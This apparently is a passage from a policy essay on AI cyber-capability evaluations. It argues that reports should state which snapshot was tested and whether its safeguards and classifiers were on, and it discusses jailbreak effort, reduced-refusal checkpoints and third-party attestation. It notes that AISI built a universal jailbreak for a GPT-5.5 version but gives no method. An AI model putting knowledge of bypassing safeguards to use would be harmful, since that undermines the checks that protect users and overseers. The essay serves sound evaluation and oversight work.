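| Someone who gets past the safeguards | The released model at high effort, with filters off and as few refusals as possible | Too low if any safeguard blocked the work, or if removing refusals damaged the model's skills |
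| A holder of the weights | The strongest version that a capable team could make by further training | Too low from any unmodified version |

An early snapshot would usually make the score too low for all four. A version specialised for cyber work would usually make it too high for anyone who can't get that version or build one like it.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, but an ordinary Fable user gets much less help with hacking than a vetted Mythos user. Fable 5 made no progress in cyber tests that Anthropic ran with the classifiers set to block flagged requests, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards. In the product, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. If the classifiers caught every attack request, an ordinary Fable user would get less than half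 of the performance that the shared weights allow, and probably even less because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

Vetted users' access also differs between companies. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, so a test without filters describes their access well. The same kind of test would overstate what vetted users of GPT-5.5 could do, because OpenAI still blocked some of their requests. A capability score also doesn't include the risk that a vetted user who turned to crime would get caught. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day data retention by default for its Mythos models so that it can monitor their use.

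To judge the threat from someone who tries to get past the safeguards, a reader needs to know both what the model can do without them and how much work it takes to defeat them. Two models with the same score without safeguards could pose very different risks if one takes an afternoon to jailbreak and the other takes months. AISI's experts needed six hours to build a universal jailbreak for a pre-launch version of GPT-5.5. For Fable 5, Anthropic reports over 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing without a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. These hours aren't directly comparable, since the bug-bounty testers may have been less skilled than AISI's team.

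As with Kimi K3, an unmodified model's score is only a minimum for what people who have the weights can get from it. These people include anyone who downloads an open-weight model and, in the worst case, thieves who steal a closed one.

### GPT-5.5 as "comparable" and "generally available"

AISI published its GPT-5.5 results on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026) summarised them the same day in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, calling GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, "but unlike Mythos it's generally available right now". Two weeks later, Schneier (2026) made the same two points in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

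Both points were correct. The two models got similar scores in the results AISI had published. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and through its developer interface, while Anthropic had decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Neither writer claimed more than this. These facts don't establish that anyone with an account could now hack about as well as Anthropic's selected partners, though a reader who sees them together might infer it.

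AISI's Mythos scores came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic's partners apparently had a stronger one, so the comparison understated what they could do. For GPT-5.5, AISI had received both the launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals, and OpenAI doesn't specify which produced the scores. If it was the reduced-refusal checkpoint, or if the outer filters were off, the comparison overstated what ordinary customers could do. Either error would make the gap between the public and Anthropic's partners look smaller than it was.

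At the time, a careful reader could have caught only the error about GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card, published a week earlier, described both the extra checkpoint and the filters. On the page that introduces the card, OpenAI also warns that its results come from tests in an "offline setting" unless it notes otherwise. AISI didn't disclose the newer Mythos checkpoint until May.

Axios covered access better. On 5 May it reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview, but cautioned that neither model's cyber capabilities were available to everyone. Anthropic had given only around 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI kept strict guardrails on its public models and gave versions with fewer guardrails only to vetted defenders.

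The broader conclusion was most accurate for people who could bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards. If the safeguards at launch were no stronger than the ones AISI had broken, a skilled attacker could probably have come close to the tested performance.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are also more "comparable" at some skills than at others. On CyScenarioBench, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2%, only about 3 points above GPT-5.5, and Epoch uses that name for the stronger April version. Irregular told Epoch that the labs' numbers could be compared, although Anthropic later stated in a table footnote that each lab's scores come from different tasks. But Epoch considers the April version much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Willison and Schneier both describe the tests as measuring how well models find vulnerabilities. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so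 the public scores couldn't show which model was better at that.

The Decoder took the comparison further and suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution, though it also said a shortage of computing power might have slowed the rollout. Epoch describes a related argument from sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and had launched without leading to a cyber catastrophe.

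The public had GPT-5.5 with its filters on, but both arguments treat its release as a public trial of Mythos-level hacking. A quiet launch could equally mean that the filters worked, or that attackers needed more than a few weeks to make use of the model.

### Objections to naming the variant

Missing details about safeguards clearly matter, as Astra's exploit-writing scores at two levels of access show. Snapshots taken near the end of training may well perform about the same in most cases, but few developers have published scores for pairs of snapshots, so nobody outside the companies can say how often they do. The two Mythos Preview results differed enough for AISI to revise its estimates, and readers can't spot such a case in advance. Where the difference between variants is small, the developer can say so in one sentence, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's checkpoints.

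I find a second objection more serious. Developers often run these tests to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Bowen and colleagues discuss the view that such a case needs only one convincing argument, such as one that puts an upper bound on capability. If the most capable variant can't carry out a serious attack, weaker ones can't either, and the public doesn't need a description of each.

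This is a good argument for running fewer tests, but readers still need to know which variant the developer used in its one test to tell whether the score is an upper bound. Even a "helpful-only" variant may not show a model's full capability, because removing refusals can damage its skills. Unknown prompts or better tools might also improve the results, so Bowen and colleagues treat every capability result as a lower bound and advise policymakers to keep a safety margin, though readers can't judge how large it should be without knowing the variant.

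Once a model becomes dangerous, its developer can also no longer argue that it is safe because it is unable to do serious harm. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber capability High, so the case for releasing it had to rest partly on safeguards. An upper bound on capability can't show that those safeguards work, so testers need the deployed version to check them.

Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also guide longer-term planning, including for when someone gets around a model's refusals. I think this is convincing for capable models. It is less convincing for a small model that fails easy tasks even when it attempts them, because a single, clearly labelled result may be enough for today's decision.

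Another worry is that details about variants could help attackers or rivals. Developers have said little in public about why they leave the variant out, but they do give reasons for withholding other information. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures, the stated reason for not naming its largest public training datasets is to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". That concern is reasonable for training data, which a competitor could copy, but much weaker for a snapshot's date, from which a competitor could learn roughly how long the company took from training to release.

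Attackers would gain little from learning which variant was tested. They already know public models have filters, and many can choose the effort setting. Some details are more sensitive, such as how testers defeated a safeguard or the data they used to train an attack version. A report can leave those out and still state that the tested model had its filters off or had extra cyber training.

McCaslin and colleagues propose third-party attestation for sensitive details, in which an independent body vouches for what the report leaves out. Their standard lists ways around safeguards and some methods of drawing out a model's abilities as details that may need attestation. It does not list the name of the tested version, but developers may use attestation for anything they reasonably believe they shouldn't publish. Bowen and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which government institutes would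 write public summaries of the full results for the model card.

An attestation could be as short as "We confirm that the tested snapshot is the released one, and that the testers had switched off its cyber classifiers." But its reliability would depend on the institute's access. AISI could not have attested that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for early access may also hesitate to complain. Legal powers would help with both problems. Bowen and colleagues point to Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets authorities evaluate general-purpose models themselves, through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

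Developers may also finish the final version too late for anyone to test it properly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and they ask developers to disclose how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment. A developer short of time can still test an earlier snapshot and say that it did so. It can also run the long tests early and repeat a sample of them at the end. Anthropic, for example, tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training and then the final release candidate.

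Outside testers can repeat their tests after launch. SecureBio planned to repeat its biology tests on the released GPT-5.5 and, in OpenAI's words, "to report any differences as needed". A later test can't inform the original release decision, but it can correct the public record and show whether the developer's safety margin was large enough. Testers need to publish the result even when nothing changed. If they report only differences they consider important, readers can't tell whether a repeat found no important differences or never took place.
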